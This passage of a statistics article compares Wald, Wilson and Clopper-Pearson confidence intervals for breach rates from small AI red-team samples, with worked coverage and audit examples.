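# Confidence intervals for breach rates from small red-team samples: Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and when each misleads

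## Breach rates, the binomial model and what a confidence interval promises

A breach rate is the share of attacks on an AI system that succeed. Red teams attack a system to find out how it fails, then report this rate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, applies the term to any structured effort to test an AI system for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from its military origins into cybersecurity and AI, and argues that it began as an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed to a hunt for flaws in individual models.

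Breach rates often come from a small number of attacks, so chance can change them a good deal. The usual way to express how much is a confidence interval, a range of rates computed from the counts. Several formulas give nearly the same range when the counts are large, but with 20 attacks and one success they differ enough to change what a reader concludes, and the formula in most introductory textbooks is the worst of them.

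### Trials, breaches and two different rates

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, objects in *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* that people now use "red-teaming" for all kinds of AI testing, when it is only one phase of a broader process. The loose usage also causes trouble for statistics, because finding a flaw and measuring a rate require different records. A team that only wants to find a flaw can stop at its first success and ignore the failed attempts, but to measure a rate it must define an attempt beforehand and count every one.

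Suppose a team sends a chatbot 20 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to make it ignore its rules), each in a fresh conversation, and a grader marks each reply as a violation or as harmless. Each prompt and its reply form a trial, which is one attack attempt with a yes-or-no outcome. If the team instead held 20 long conversations and graded each conversation once, each conversation would be a trial, however many messages it contained. A breach is a trial whose outcome the test counts as a failure. With k breaches in n trials, the observed breach rate is k/n, so one breach in 20 trials gives 5%.

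The true breach rate, p, is the probability that a trial ends in a breach under the stated attack process, meaning this version of the model, this pool of prompts, these attackers and this grading rule. The team can't observe p, so it uses the observed rate, k/n, as an estimate. Changing any part of the process, such as using a stricter grader, changes p, so a breach rate has no definite meaning without a description of the process.

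It can also be unclear which prompts a breach rate covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a technical report from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions more broadly. Likewise, a red team can ask how often these 20 prompts work or how often prompts of this kind work. Most readers of a breach rate want to know the second, and the rest of the arithmetic assumes that p has that meaning.

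### The binomial model

To get from k/n to a statement about p, one needs a model of how k varies by chance. The standard choice is the binomial distribution. If X stands for the number of breaches, the probability of exactly k breaches in n trials is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular arrangement, such as a breach on trial 7 and no other. C(n, k) counts the possible arrangements. A single breach can fall on any of 20 trials, so C(20, 1) = 20.

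If a system has a true breach rate of 5% and a team runs 20 trials, the binomial formula gives a 35.8% probability of no breaches (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times), 37.7% for one breach, 18.9% for two and 7.5% for three or more. Several teams could therefore test the same system in the same way and report 0%, 5% and 10% without any of them making a mistake. Even a system with a true rate of 15% would get through 20 trials without a breach about 3.9% of the time.

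The binomial model makes four assumptions. The number of trials is fixed in advance, so the team does not stop early because of its results. Each trial has exactly two outcomes, so the grader must decide whether a half-successful attack counts as a breach. The probability of a breach is the same in every trial. The trials are also independent, so a breach in trial 3 does not change the probability of a breach in trial 4. Red teams often violate these assumptions, since attackers learn from their successes, reuse prompts and sometimes stop after a success.

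The binomial model's assumption of a constant p can hold even when some prompts are more dangerous than others, provided the prompts are drawn at random. Suppose half the prompts in a large pool always cause a breach and half never do. If the team draws 20 prompts at random, each draw has a 50% chance of a breach, and the binomial model with p = 50% describes the count correctly. But if the team keeps rerunning one fixed list with ten prompts of each sort, it gets exactly ten breaches every time, whereas the model predicts that the count will vary. NIST reports a milder form of this in real benchmark data, where intervals from the simple average of the scores are valid for the wider universe of questions but wider than necessary for the fixed set. Whether the model fits therefore depends partly on whether the team wants to estimate the breach rate for the whole pool or for its fixed list.

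### What the 95% refers to

If many red teams each ran 20 trials against the same system under the same process, and each used the same formula to compute a 95% confidence interval from its count, their counts would differ and so would their intervals. The 95% means only that, if the formula works as intended, 95% of these intervals would contain p. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, credit the construction to Jerzy Neyman, who stressed that the 95% describes a long sequence of intervals from valid models, not any single interval.

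Most people instead take a published 95% interval to have a 95% chance of containing the true rate. Greenland and colleagues list this among 25 common misinterpretations, because the true value either lies between the two printed numbers or it does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the mistake the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and traces it to confusing what can be said before the data arrive with what can be said afterwards. An interval has a fixed chance of containing p before the data are collected, but the theory gives no probability for the particular interval computed from them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found that misunderstandings of confidence intervals are prevalent in every population researchers have examined, including people with long experience.

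Misreading a confidence interval as a probability statement about p often does little harm with large samples, but with small ones it can lead to absurd conclusions, as the textbook interval for zero breaches will show. A probability statement about p requires an added assumption about which rates were plausible before the test, which is the Bayesian approach.

The 95% also holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, as Greenland and colleagues point out. They include assumptions that rarely appear in the formula, such as that nobody chose which results to present after seeing them. For this reason, they describe a confidence interval as a best-case measure of uncertainty. For a red team, this means that an interval accounts only for chance variation in 20 trials.

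### Actual coverage

Even when every assumption holds, a formula that carries the label "95%" may deliver some other percentage. The label is the confidence level, or nominal coverage. The actual coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval does contain p, and for a binomial count anyone can compute it exactly. The recipe has three steps. Fix n and p. For each possible count k from 0 to n, work out the interval and check whether it contains p. Then add up the binomial probabilities of the counts that pass:

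actual coverage at (n, p) = sum of P(X = k) over every k whose interval contains p

Coverage depends on p, which the team does not know, so each formula has a curve of coverages instead of a single value. Minimum coverage is the lowest point on that curve. Average coverage is the curve's mean, usually with equal weight on every p between 0 and 1. A formula can average 95% and still fall well short at particular rates. Equal weighting is also somewhat suspect for red-teaming, because it gives rates below 10% only a tenth of the total weight, and a developer who has worked on a system's defenses will hope its true rate is in that range.

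Statisticians disagree about which summary should count. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) argued that a 95% interval should cover the true value approximately 95% of the time. They reasoned that most statistical models only approximate reality anyway, so a strict guarantee inside the model adds little and makes the intervals wider. George Casella disagreed in a comment printed with the article: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta, who also commented, sided with him and asked whether anyone would hire a fortune teller who is right less often than she advertises when another exceeds her advertised accuracy.

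In red teaming, the binomial model is usually only an approximation to what attackers do, which favors the relaxed standard. But someone who relies on an upper limit to call a system safe needs adequate coverage at the breach rates in question, and an average over all rates can hide a shortfall there. The Wilson interval meets the relaxed standard, and the Clopper-Pearson interval meets the strict one. Both are better than the textbook interval, and the commentators accepted the article's conclusion that statisticians should discard that one.

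### The Wald interval

That textbook interval is the Wald interval, after the large-sample test from which it derives. Its reasoning goes as follows. If many teams ran n trials each, their observed rates would scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). By the central limit theorem the scatter approaches the bell-shaped normal curve as n grows, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. Since p is unknown, the formula uses k/n in its place:

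k/n ± 1.96 × √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n)

This calculation makes two approximations. It replaces a discrete and often skewed distribution with a smooth symmetric curve, and it uses the estimate k/n in place of p in the standard deviation. Both approximations can be badly wrong when the counts are small.

With 0 breaches in 20 trials, k/n and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this means that 20 failed attacks prove the system can never be breached. The common misreading of the 95% would also give a 95% probability that p is exactly zero, which is absurd. With 1 breach in 20 the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, and with 3 breaches from −0.6% to 30.6%, although a breach rate can't be negative. Software can cut the interval off at zero without reducing its coverage, but this only hides a sign of the problem and doesn't change the upper limit, which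 is too low for 1 breach in 20. A system with a true breach rate of 20% would show one breach or none in 6.9% of such samples, which is not especially rare, yet 20% lies well outside the interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that several recent works on evaluating language models recommend or use this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). When they applied it to a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0 to 1.

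Strange endpoints would be tolerable if the interval still covered p as often as its confidence level implies. One can check the coverage by hand for 20 trials and a true rate of 5%. The table lists each relevant count, its probability and the resulting Wald interval.

| Breaches in 20 | Probability if p = 5% | Wald 95% interval | Contains 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0% to 0% | no |
| 1 | 37.7% | −4.6% to 14.6% | yes |
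| 2 | 18.9% | −3.1% to 23.1% | yes |
| 3 | 6.0% | −0.6% to 30.6% | yes |
| 4 | 1.3% | 2.5% to 37.5% | yes |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | lower limit 6.0% or higher | no |

The four rows marked "yes" add up to 63.9%, so an interval labeled 95% misses the true rate more than a third of the time. Almost all of the misses come from the first row, where the team saw no breach and the interval has no width.

When a sample has no breaches, the Wald interval misses any p above zero, so its coverage can never exceed one minus the probability of seeing no breaches. With 20 trials and a true rate of 1%, that probability is 81.8%, and the interval covers the true rate in only about 18.2% of samples. The probability of no breaches in 20 trials falls to 5% only when the true rate reaches about 13.9%, so the Wald interval cannot achieve 95% coverage at any lower rate. For any fixed sample size, coverage approaches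 zero as p approaches zero, so the minimum coverage of the Wald interval is effectively zero.

A higher confidence level does not help. Brown and colleagues found that the 99% version at n = 20 had coverage below 99% at every p and averaged only 88.3%.

### Why larger samples do not settle it

On average, the trouble fades slowly as trials accumulate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with true rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and at 100 trials the 95% Wald interval still covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, but the average gives little weight to low rates.

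Exact calculations by Brown and colleagues show that coverage does not improve smoothly. With 100 trials, it is 0.952 at a true rate of 10.6% and 0.911 at 10.7%. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs steadily as trials are added, reaches 0.945 at 591 trials, and drops to 0.792 at 592. It recovers to 0.948 by 953 trials and falls to 0.852 at 954. Coverage can also fall with more trials at a true rate of 50%, where the normal approximation should be at its best. It is 0.959 with 20 trials and 0.919 with 40.

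Coverage drops suddenly because a breach count is a whole number, so 100 trials can produce only 101 results and therefore only 101 intervals. As p moves, it stays inside the same set of intervals for a while and coverage changes gradually. When p passes out of one of them, coverage loses the whole probability of that count at once. This explains both drops above. With 6 breaches in 100 trials, the Wald interval ends at about 10.65%, so it includes a true rate of 10.6% but not 10.7%. At 10.7%, a team gets exactly 6 breaches in about 4.3% of samples, which accounts for the fall. With 1 breach in 591 trials, the upper limit is just above 0.5%, and one more trial without a breach moves it just below. At a true rate of 0.5%, about 15.3% of samples have exactly one breach, so coverage falls from 0.945 to 0.792.

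Brown and colleagues acknowledge that any interval that depends only on the count will show jumps like these, though some formulas keep them smaller and center them closer to 95%. The Wald interval has a second source of error because it is symmetric around k/n and doesn't account for the skew of the binomial distribution, which has a long tail toward higher counts at low rates.

Textbooks have long attached conditions to the Wald interval because it can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues collected these conditions from 11 popular texts. The most familiar is that np and n(1 − p) must both be at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter books. A red team cannot check this, because p is unknown. Even when the condition is met, the interval can fall short of its stated coverage. In the example with 100 trials and a true rate of 10.7%, np is 10.7, which satisfies even the strict version, but coverage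 is 91.1%. With 1,279 trials at a true rate of 0.5%, np is about 6.4 and coverage is 87.5%. Brown and colleagues also proved that, as n grows, the minimum coverage over all rates that meet the condition tends to no more than 87.5% for a threshold of 5 and no more than 92.6% for a threshold of 10.

Some books replace p with k/n, so the rule requires at least 5 breaches and at least 5 trials without one. A team can check that version, but passing the check does not restore 95% coverage, because coverage is calculated over all the samples the team might have drawn, including those that fail the rule. In a small red-team exercise, the more immediate problem is that the rule can leave a team with no interval to report. Results of 0, 1 and 3 breaches in 20 all fail it.

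## The Wilson interval

The Wald interval estimates the chance variation in k/n from k/n itself, so an unlucky count distorts both the estimate and its margin of error. Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, avoided this problem. Gridgeman and Mac Lane (2008), in *Wilson, Edwin Bidwell*, write that he also pointed out that a true value cannot have a probable location, and showed how to state the probability that an interval will contain it. They therefore give him priority over Neyman, whom Greenland and colleagues credit with the confidence interval.

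### Deriving the limits

The Wilson interval consists of every possible breach rate that a test against the data does not reject. If the true rate were p, the standard error (the standard deviation of the observed rate k/n) would be √(p(1 − p)/n). The test rejects p if k/n is more than z standard errors away from p, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

With 1 breach in 20 attempts, the observed rate is 5%. If the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be 8.9 percentage points and the observed rate would be 1.68 standard errors away, so the Wilson interval includes 20%. It excludes 25%, which is 2.07 standard errors from the observed rate, and 0.5%, which is 2.85 away.

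Nobody needs to test the candidates one by one, because the limits are the two rates that lie exactly z standard errors from k/n:

(k/n − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

Since p appears on both sides, multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n = 0

Its two roots are the limits of the Wilson interval:

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

At 95% confidence, z² is 3.84, so for 1 breach in 20 the quadratic becomes 23.84p² − 5.84p + 0.05 = 0. The roots are 0.0089 and 0.2361, so the interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

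This interval extends 4.1 points below the observed rate and 18.6 points above it. It is asymmetric because each limit has its own standard error, which is about 2.1 points at a true rate of 0.9% and 9.5 points at 23.6%. When the true rate is near zero, the observed rate varies little by chance, so a small gap between the two is enough to reject that true rate.

The limits also always stay between 0% and 100%, as *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) shows for all possible inputs. At a candidate rate of zero, the standard error is zero, so a single breach rules out that rate. If there were no breaches, zero fits the data perfectly and becomes the lower limit.

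### The center and the width

The midpoint of the interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²). At 95% confidence, z²/2 is 1.92, so the midpoint is the breach rate after adding about two breaches and two non-breaches to the results. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write the midpoint as a weighted average of k/n and one half. With 20 trials, k/n gets 83.9% of the weight and one half gets 16.1%. With 100 trials, the weight on one half falls to 3.7%.

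The width of the Wilson interval depends on a weighted average of the variance at k/n and the variance at a rate of one half, with the same weights as in the midpoint. When a team sees no breaches, the first variance is zero but the second is not, so the Wilson interval keeps a sensible width while the Wald interval has zero width.

The table gives calculated results for 20 trials, with the Wald interval for comparison.

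| Breaches in 20 | Observed rate | Center of Wilson interval | Wilson 95% interval | Wald 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.1% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 12.3% | 0.9% to 23.6% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 16.4% | 2.8% to 30.1% | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 20.6% | 5.2% to 36.0% | −0.6% to 30.6% |

The Wilson interval improves on the Wald interval mostly by being better placed, not by being wider. With 3 breaches in 20 trials, it is slightly narrower, at 30.8 percentage points against 31.3. Agresti and Coull show that it is narrower whenever the observed rate is far enough from 0% and 100%, which for 20 trials means between about 13% and 87%. Brown and colleagues found that the two intervals have almost the same expected length when averaged over all true rates.

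The algebra of the Wilson interval pulls its center toward one half, and this pull reflects no evidence about the system. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) uses the term "shrinkage estimator" for the center, and Wilson himself suggested that people who allow two standard errors would use (k + 2)/(n + 4) as their estimate. Agresti and Coull give a formula for the average squared error of this estimate. By that formula, with 20 trials, the error is smaller than that of k/n only if the true rate lies between about 20% and 80%. A system hardened against attack should have a breach rate well below that range, so its red team should report k/n as the rate and use the Wilson limits only for the uncertainty.

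### Coverage with 20 trials

At a true breach rate of 5%, the Wald interval contained the true rate in only 63.9% of samples. In the table above, the Wilson intervals for 0, 1 and 2 breaches all contain 5%. The interval for 3 breaches starts at 5.2%, just above the true rate, and the intervals for higher counts start higher still. The Wilson interval's actual coverage is therefore the probability of at most two breaches, which is 92.5%. This is somewhat below the nominal 95% but far above the Wald interval's coverage.

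At a true rate of 5%, every miss comes from a team that saw three or more breaches and reported a lower limit above the true rate. No team reports an upper limit below the true rate, because even a team with no breaches has an upper limit of 16.1%. With 20 trials, whenever the true rate is below 16.1%, a Wilson interval that misses makes the system look worse than it is. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the Wilson limits are less accurate individually than as a pair, because their errors partly offset each other.

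At low rates, coverage jumps each time p passes the lower limit for another count, then falls until the next one. These are the calculated coverage values around the first four lower limits in 20 trials.

| Breaches in 20 | Lower limit | Coverage just below this rate | Coverage just above this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89% | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 2.79% | 89.4% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 5.24% | 91.6% | 98.1% |
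| 4 | 8.07% | 92.8% | 98.1% |

The drops become shallower as the breach rate increases. The first is by far the deepest, and it occurs at rates that a well-defended system might have.

### How a single breach misleads

Suppose the true breach rate is 0.8% and a team runs 20 trials. The expected number of breaches is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.40. One breach is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so Wilson's test rejects 0.8%. If the count followed a normal curve, a result at least that high would occur about 1.8% of the time. The actual probability of at least one breach is 14.8%. The normal curve fits very poorly here because the count cannot fall below zero and is usually exactly zero.

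The lower limit after one breach is therefore too high. At any true rate below 0.89%, only the interval for zero breaches contains that rate, so coverage equals the probability of seeing no breaches. This probability falls from 100% at a true rate of zero to 83.7% just below 0.89%.

The same drop appears in large samples. When breaches are rare and trials are many, the binomial distribution is close to the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of breaches, λ = np. Its standard deviation is √λ and its probability of no breaches is e^(−λ). For one breach, the lower limit satisfies

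1 − λ = z × √λ

Squaring both sides gives λ² − (2 + z²)λ + 1 = 0, and the smaller root at 95% confidence is 0.1765. The lower limit therefore lies at about p = 0.1765/n. When p is just below this limit, coverage is e^(−0.1765), or 0.838. Brown and colleagues report the same limiting value, as do Agresti and Coull.

With more trials, the drop in coverage occurs at a true rate closer to zero but does not get smaller. Agresti and Coull found a minimum coverage of 83.5% at a true rate of 1.8% with 10 trials, and 83.8% at a true rate of 0.2% with 100 trials. Collecting more data may even lower coverage. At a true rate of 0.2%, calculated coverage is 96.1% with 20 trials, 83.8% with 88 and 98.6% with 89. Raising the confidence level helps only partly, since the coverage of 99% intervals still falls to 88.9% in large samples.

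When a red team uses the Wilson interval, the risk is overstating the minimum breach rate. If a system's true rate is 0.5%, about 9.5% of teams running 20 trials will see at least one breach, and all of their intervals will exclude the true rate. A team that sees exactly one breach will report a rate of at least 0.9%, based on a single event that could easily have happened by chance.

Suppose a developer has promised to keep the breach rate at or below 0.5%, and an auditor declares a violation whenever the lower Wilson limit exceeds 0.5%. A system with a breach rate of exactly 0.5% would fail this audit 9.5% of the time. Most readers would expect about 2.5% from a 95% interval with its errors split evenly between the two ends.

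The mistake is small in absolute terms, since 0.9% and 0.5% are both low rates. It doesn't affect the upper limit of 23.6%, which usually matters more to someone deciding whether the system is safe enough to release. The lower limit matters when someone uses it to show that a defense has failed or to calculate the fewest breaches users should expect.

### Repairing the lower limit

Since the normal curve causes the problem, Brown and colleagues proposed using the Poisson distribution instead for the smallest counts. In their modified Wilson interval, the lower limit after k breaches is λ/n, where λ is the expected count at which the probability of seeing fewer than k breaches is 95%. For one breach, this means solving e^(−λ) = 0.95, which gives λ = 0.051. For two breaches λ is 0.355, and for three it is 0.818. They apply the change to counts of 1 and 2 when n is below 50, and also to a count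 of 3 when n is roughly 51 to 100. When all but k attempts are breaches, they use the same λ to set the upper limit at 1 − λ/n.

The calculation puts the whole 5% error allowance on the lower limit, instead of the usual 2.5%. The upper limit needs no allowance because, at breach rates this low, the true rate is never above it.

With 20 trials, the repair reduces the lower limit from 0.89% to 0.26% after one breach and from 2.8% to 1.8% after two. The limits for 0 and 3 breaches stay the same. In the audit example, a single breach no longer triggers a violation, and the chance of wrongly failing a system with a true breach rate of 0.5% drops from 9.5% to about 0.4%. The repair also removes the first two drops in coverage. For true rates below 10%, the lowest calculated coverage with 20 trials is then 91.6%, which occurs at a true rate just below the lower limit for three breaches.

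Agresti and Coull suggested a simpler version that changes only the lower limit for one breach, setting it to the same value, 0.051/n. This removes the deepest drop in coverage but leaves the next one, just below the lower limit for two breaches, so minimum coverage in large samples rises only to 0.895.

In their comment on the article by Brown and colleagues, Agresti and Coull also pointed out that other intervals may perform decently once one allows changes near the boundary. Brown and colleagues conceded that their choice was "somewhat ad hoc", but thought the Wilson repair defensible because the Poisson approximation is clearly more accurate there. Casella preferred a continuity correction, which adjusts the normal test for the fact that counts are whole numbers and changes the limits at every count. Brown and colleagues rejected this because it makes the intervals much wider, with coverage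 well above 95%. For a red team with one or two breaches, the Poisson repair is preferable because it changes only the lower limit, which causes the trouble. The report should still name the modification, because most software that offers a "Wilson interval" will return a lower limit of 0.9% for one breach in 20.

### Good average coverage and low breach rates

The unmodified interval does well away from the boundary. Brown and colleagues calculated that its minimum coverage in large samples is 0.92 when the expected number of breaches, np, is at least 1; 0.936 when np is at least 5; and 0.938 when np is at least 10. The corresponding figures for the Wald interval are 0.860, 0.870 and 0.905, so the Wilson interval has higher minimum coverage with at least one expected breach than the Wald interval has with at least ten.

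But the condition excludes the rates where the one-breach problem occurs. With 20 trials, np reaches 1 only when the true rate is at least 5%. A team testing a system with a true rate of 0.1% would need 1,000 trials for np to reach 1.

The Wilson interval looks even better when judged by its average coverage. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports a mean coverage of 95.3% for the Wilson interval with 20 trials, against 85.1% for the Wald interval. Agresti and Coull weighted every true rate between 0 and 1 equally and found mean coverage between 95.1% and 95.5% for samples from 5 to 100. With 20 trials, coverage fell below 90% over only 1% of the possible rates. They argued that most practitioners understand a confidence level as average performance over many problems, and that the interval succeeds by this standard.

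Such averages explain why recent work on AI evaluation recommends the interval with few reservations. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) use it for repeated runs of AI agents that operate computer applications. They say it has near-nominal coverage with as few as 3 runs, even when the observed success rate is near 0 or 1. This is correct on average, since the calculated mean coverage with 3 runs is 95.6%. But the mean is close to 95% partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. Coverage falls to 82.7% just below a true rate of 6.1% and rises to 100% between about 44% and 56%.

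Choosing a different set of rates can still miss the drop in coverage. Agresti and Coull also tried a weighting concentrated on low rates, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and obtained similar results. But by calculation, that weighting puts only about 0.1% of its weight on rates below 0.89%, where the deepest drop lies for 20 trials. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) examined true rates from 1% to 99% in steps of one point, which misses the deepest drop for 18 or more trials because it lies below 1%. The theoretical averages in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) have a similar gap, because they use distributions of the true rate that stay away from 0 and 1, and the drop moves into the excluded range as the number of trials grows.

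How much this matters depends on how closely true breach rates cluster near zero. If they were spread evenly between 0% and 5%, the calculated mean coverage with 20 trials would be 94.6%, and if they were spread between 0% and 1%, it would be 92.4%. Neither figure would be a serious problem for someone who reads many reports on different systems and wants most of the intervals to be right.

For a developer who keeps testing one system, the relevant coverage is the coverage at that system's true rate, not an average over many rates. If that rate is 0.8% and the team runs 20 fresh trials each month, the Wilson interval has 85.2% coverage every month, and it excludes the true rate in every month with a breach.

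## The Clopper-Pearson interval

In 1934, C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson proposed an interval whose coverage, unlike the Wilson interval's, never falls below its confidence level, whatever the true rate. Like Wilson, they included every rate that a test does not reject, but they calculated the test's probabilities from the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation.

### Deriving the limits

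Suppose a team sees k breaches in n trials. A candidate rate is too low if a system with that rate would produce k or more breaches less than 2.5% of the time. It is too high if such a system would produce k or fewer breaches less than 2.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate that passes both tests. As p rises, high counts become steadily more likely and low counts less likely, so each limit is the only solution of an equation in p:

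lower limit: P(X ≥ k) = 2.5%

upper limit: P(X ≤ k) = 2.5%

With 1 breach in 20 trials, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^20, which equals 2.5% when p is 0.13%, the lower limit. The probability of at most one breach is (1 − p)^20 + 20p(1 − p)^19, which equals 2.5% when p is 24.9%, the upper limit. If there are no breaches, the equation for the lower limit has no solution and the method sets the limit to zero. If every trial is a breach, it sets the upper limit to 100%.

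Most counts lead to equations without a simple algebraic solution, but the beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, provides the answer. Imagine drawing n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and calling each number below p a breach. The count of breaches is then binomial, and it reaches k exactly when the kth smallest number lies below p. The kth smallest of n such numbers follows the distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1), so P(X ≥ k) is the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below p. The same reasoning applies at the other end, and the limits are

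lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The 2.5% quantile is the value with 2.5% of the distribution below it, and any spreadsheet can compute it. For 3 breaches in 20 trials, the two distributions are Beta(3, 18) and Beta(4, 17), and the limits are 3.2% and 37.9%. The table compares the results with the Wilson interval.

| Breaches in 20 | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Extra width |
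|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 0.13% to 24.9% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 1.2% to 31.7% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 3.2% to 37.9% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 3.9 points |

### Why coverage cannot fall below 95%

The proof takes only a few lines. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a version for one limit and uses the lower limit to certify the reliability of AI agents.

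The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval excludes the true breach rate p in less than 5% of samples, even when samples are small, provided the trials are independent and have the same p. The lower limit is above p only when the team sees a count k so high that P(X ≥ k) is below 2.5% at that rate. If c is the smallest such count, the lower limit is too high exactly when the team sees c or more breaches, which happens in less than 2.5% of samples. By the same argument, the upper limit is too low in less than 2.5% of samples.

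With 20 trials and a true rate of 5%, the probability is 7.5% for three or more breaches and 1.6% for four or more, so c is 4. The lower limit is too high in 1.6% of samples. The upper limit is never too low, because even zero breaches has a probability of 35.8%. Coverage is therefore 98.4%, compared with 92.5% for the Wilson interval.

Coverage exceeds 95% here partly because breach counts are whole numbers, so no cutoff gives each limit exactly a 2.5% chance of error. The other reason is that when the true rate is low enough, the upper limit can't fall below it, so only the lower limit can be wrong. With 20 trials, the upper limit is at least 16.8% after any result. For a well-defended system with a true rate below that, coverage is therefore at least 97.5%. At a true rate of 50%, where either limit can be wrong, coverage is 95.9%.

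### What "exact" means

Many textbooks and software packages call the Clopper-Pearson interval the exact interval. According to Brown and colleagues, some authors use the word because the interval is based directly on the binomial distribution. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) uses it to mean that the coverage guarantee holds at every sample size. Neither meaning implies that coverage is exactly 95%.

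Average coverage is well above 95%. Agresti and Coull calculated mean coverage of 99.0% with 5 trials, 98.0% with 15, 97.3% with 30 and 96.5% with 100. With 20 trials, Clopper-Pearson coverage is between 93% and 97% at only 29.7% of possible true rates, compared with 79.2% for Wilson. The name "exact" may therefore lead people to choose an interval whose actual coverage is further from 95%.

Schilling and Doi (2014), in *A Coverage Probability Approach to Finding an Optimal Binomial Confidence Procedure*, suggest printing the average coverage beside the confidence level, or the minimum coverage if the method is approximate.

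### What the extra width costs

Thulin (2013) showed in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that, in large samples, the guarantee makes the Clopper-Pearson interval wider on average by about 1/n than either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative. This difference is almost the same regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. With 20 trials, 1/n is 5 percentage points, but this overstates the gap with the Wilson interval when breaches are rare. At a true rate of 5%, the calculated average widths are 23.8 points for Clopper-Pearson and 21.9 for Wilson.

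A team can offset the extra width by running more trials. Thulin found that Clopper-Pearson needs about 40 more trials than the Jeffreys interval to reach an average width of 5 points, for any true rate from 5% to 95%. At a true rate of 5%, Clopper-Pearson needs 329 trials and Jeffreys about 292, a difference of 13%. At 50%, Jeffreys already needs more than 1,500 trials, so 40 more is an increase of less than 3%.

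With a fixed budget, the extra width can cause an auditor to miss a real violation. Suppose a developer has promised a breach rate of at most 4%, and an auditor runs 20 trials and declares a violation if the lower limit exceeds 4%. Three breaches are enough with the Wilson interval, because they give a lower limit of 5.2%. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for three breaches is only 3.2%, so the auditor needs four. If the true rate is 15%, nearly four times the promised maximum, the auditor detects the violation in 59.5% of samples with Wilson but only 35.2% with Clopper-Pearson.

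An auditor who uses Clopper-Pearson is also less likely to accuse an honest developer. A system with a true breach rate of exactly 4% fails the audit 0.7% of the time under Clopper-Pearson and 4.4% under Wilson. Neither matches the intended 2.5%, because no whole-number cutoff gives an error rate between 0.7% and 4.4%. The choice of interval therefore determines which mistake the auditor makes more often. Finding no violation with Clopper-Pearson is only weak evidence that the developer kept the promise.

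Readers can also mistake width added by the method for uncertainty about the system. After one breach in 20 attempts, the upper limit is 24.9% with Clopper-Pearson and 23.6% with Wilson, although the evidence is the same. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) describes a larger effect of this kind in AI evaluation. It puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around the share of tasks on which every attempt failed, then converts this into limits on how often a larger number of attempts would all fail. The resulting range is wide for all four of its sets of 100 to 150 tasks. Clopper-Pearson may not account for most of this width, because the calculation also ignores how many attempts succeeded on the other tasks. The paper presents the range only as a valid baseline, but a reader who saw only the range could conclude that the data were nearly uninformative.

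### Shorter intervals with the same guarantee

Part of the extra width comes from capping the chance of error at 2.5% for each limit separately. Coverage of 95% requires only that the two chances add up to no more than 5%, so a method can allow more than 2.5% at one limit when the chance at the other is small enough.

Theodore Sterne proposed a way to do this in 1954. For each candidate rate, he listed the possible counts from most to least probable, stopping once their probabilities added up to at least 95%. The interval for an observed count contains every rate whose list includes that count. At a rate of 0.2% and 20 trials, a count of zero has a probability of 96.1%, so the list contains only zero, and Sterne's interval for one breach excludes 0.2%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for one breach includes 0.2%, because the probability of one or more breaches at that rate is 3.9%, above the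 2.5% allowed for the lower limit.

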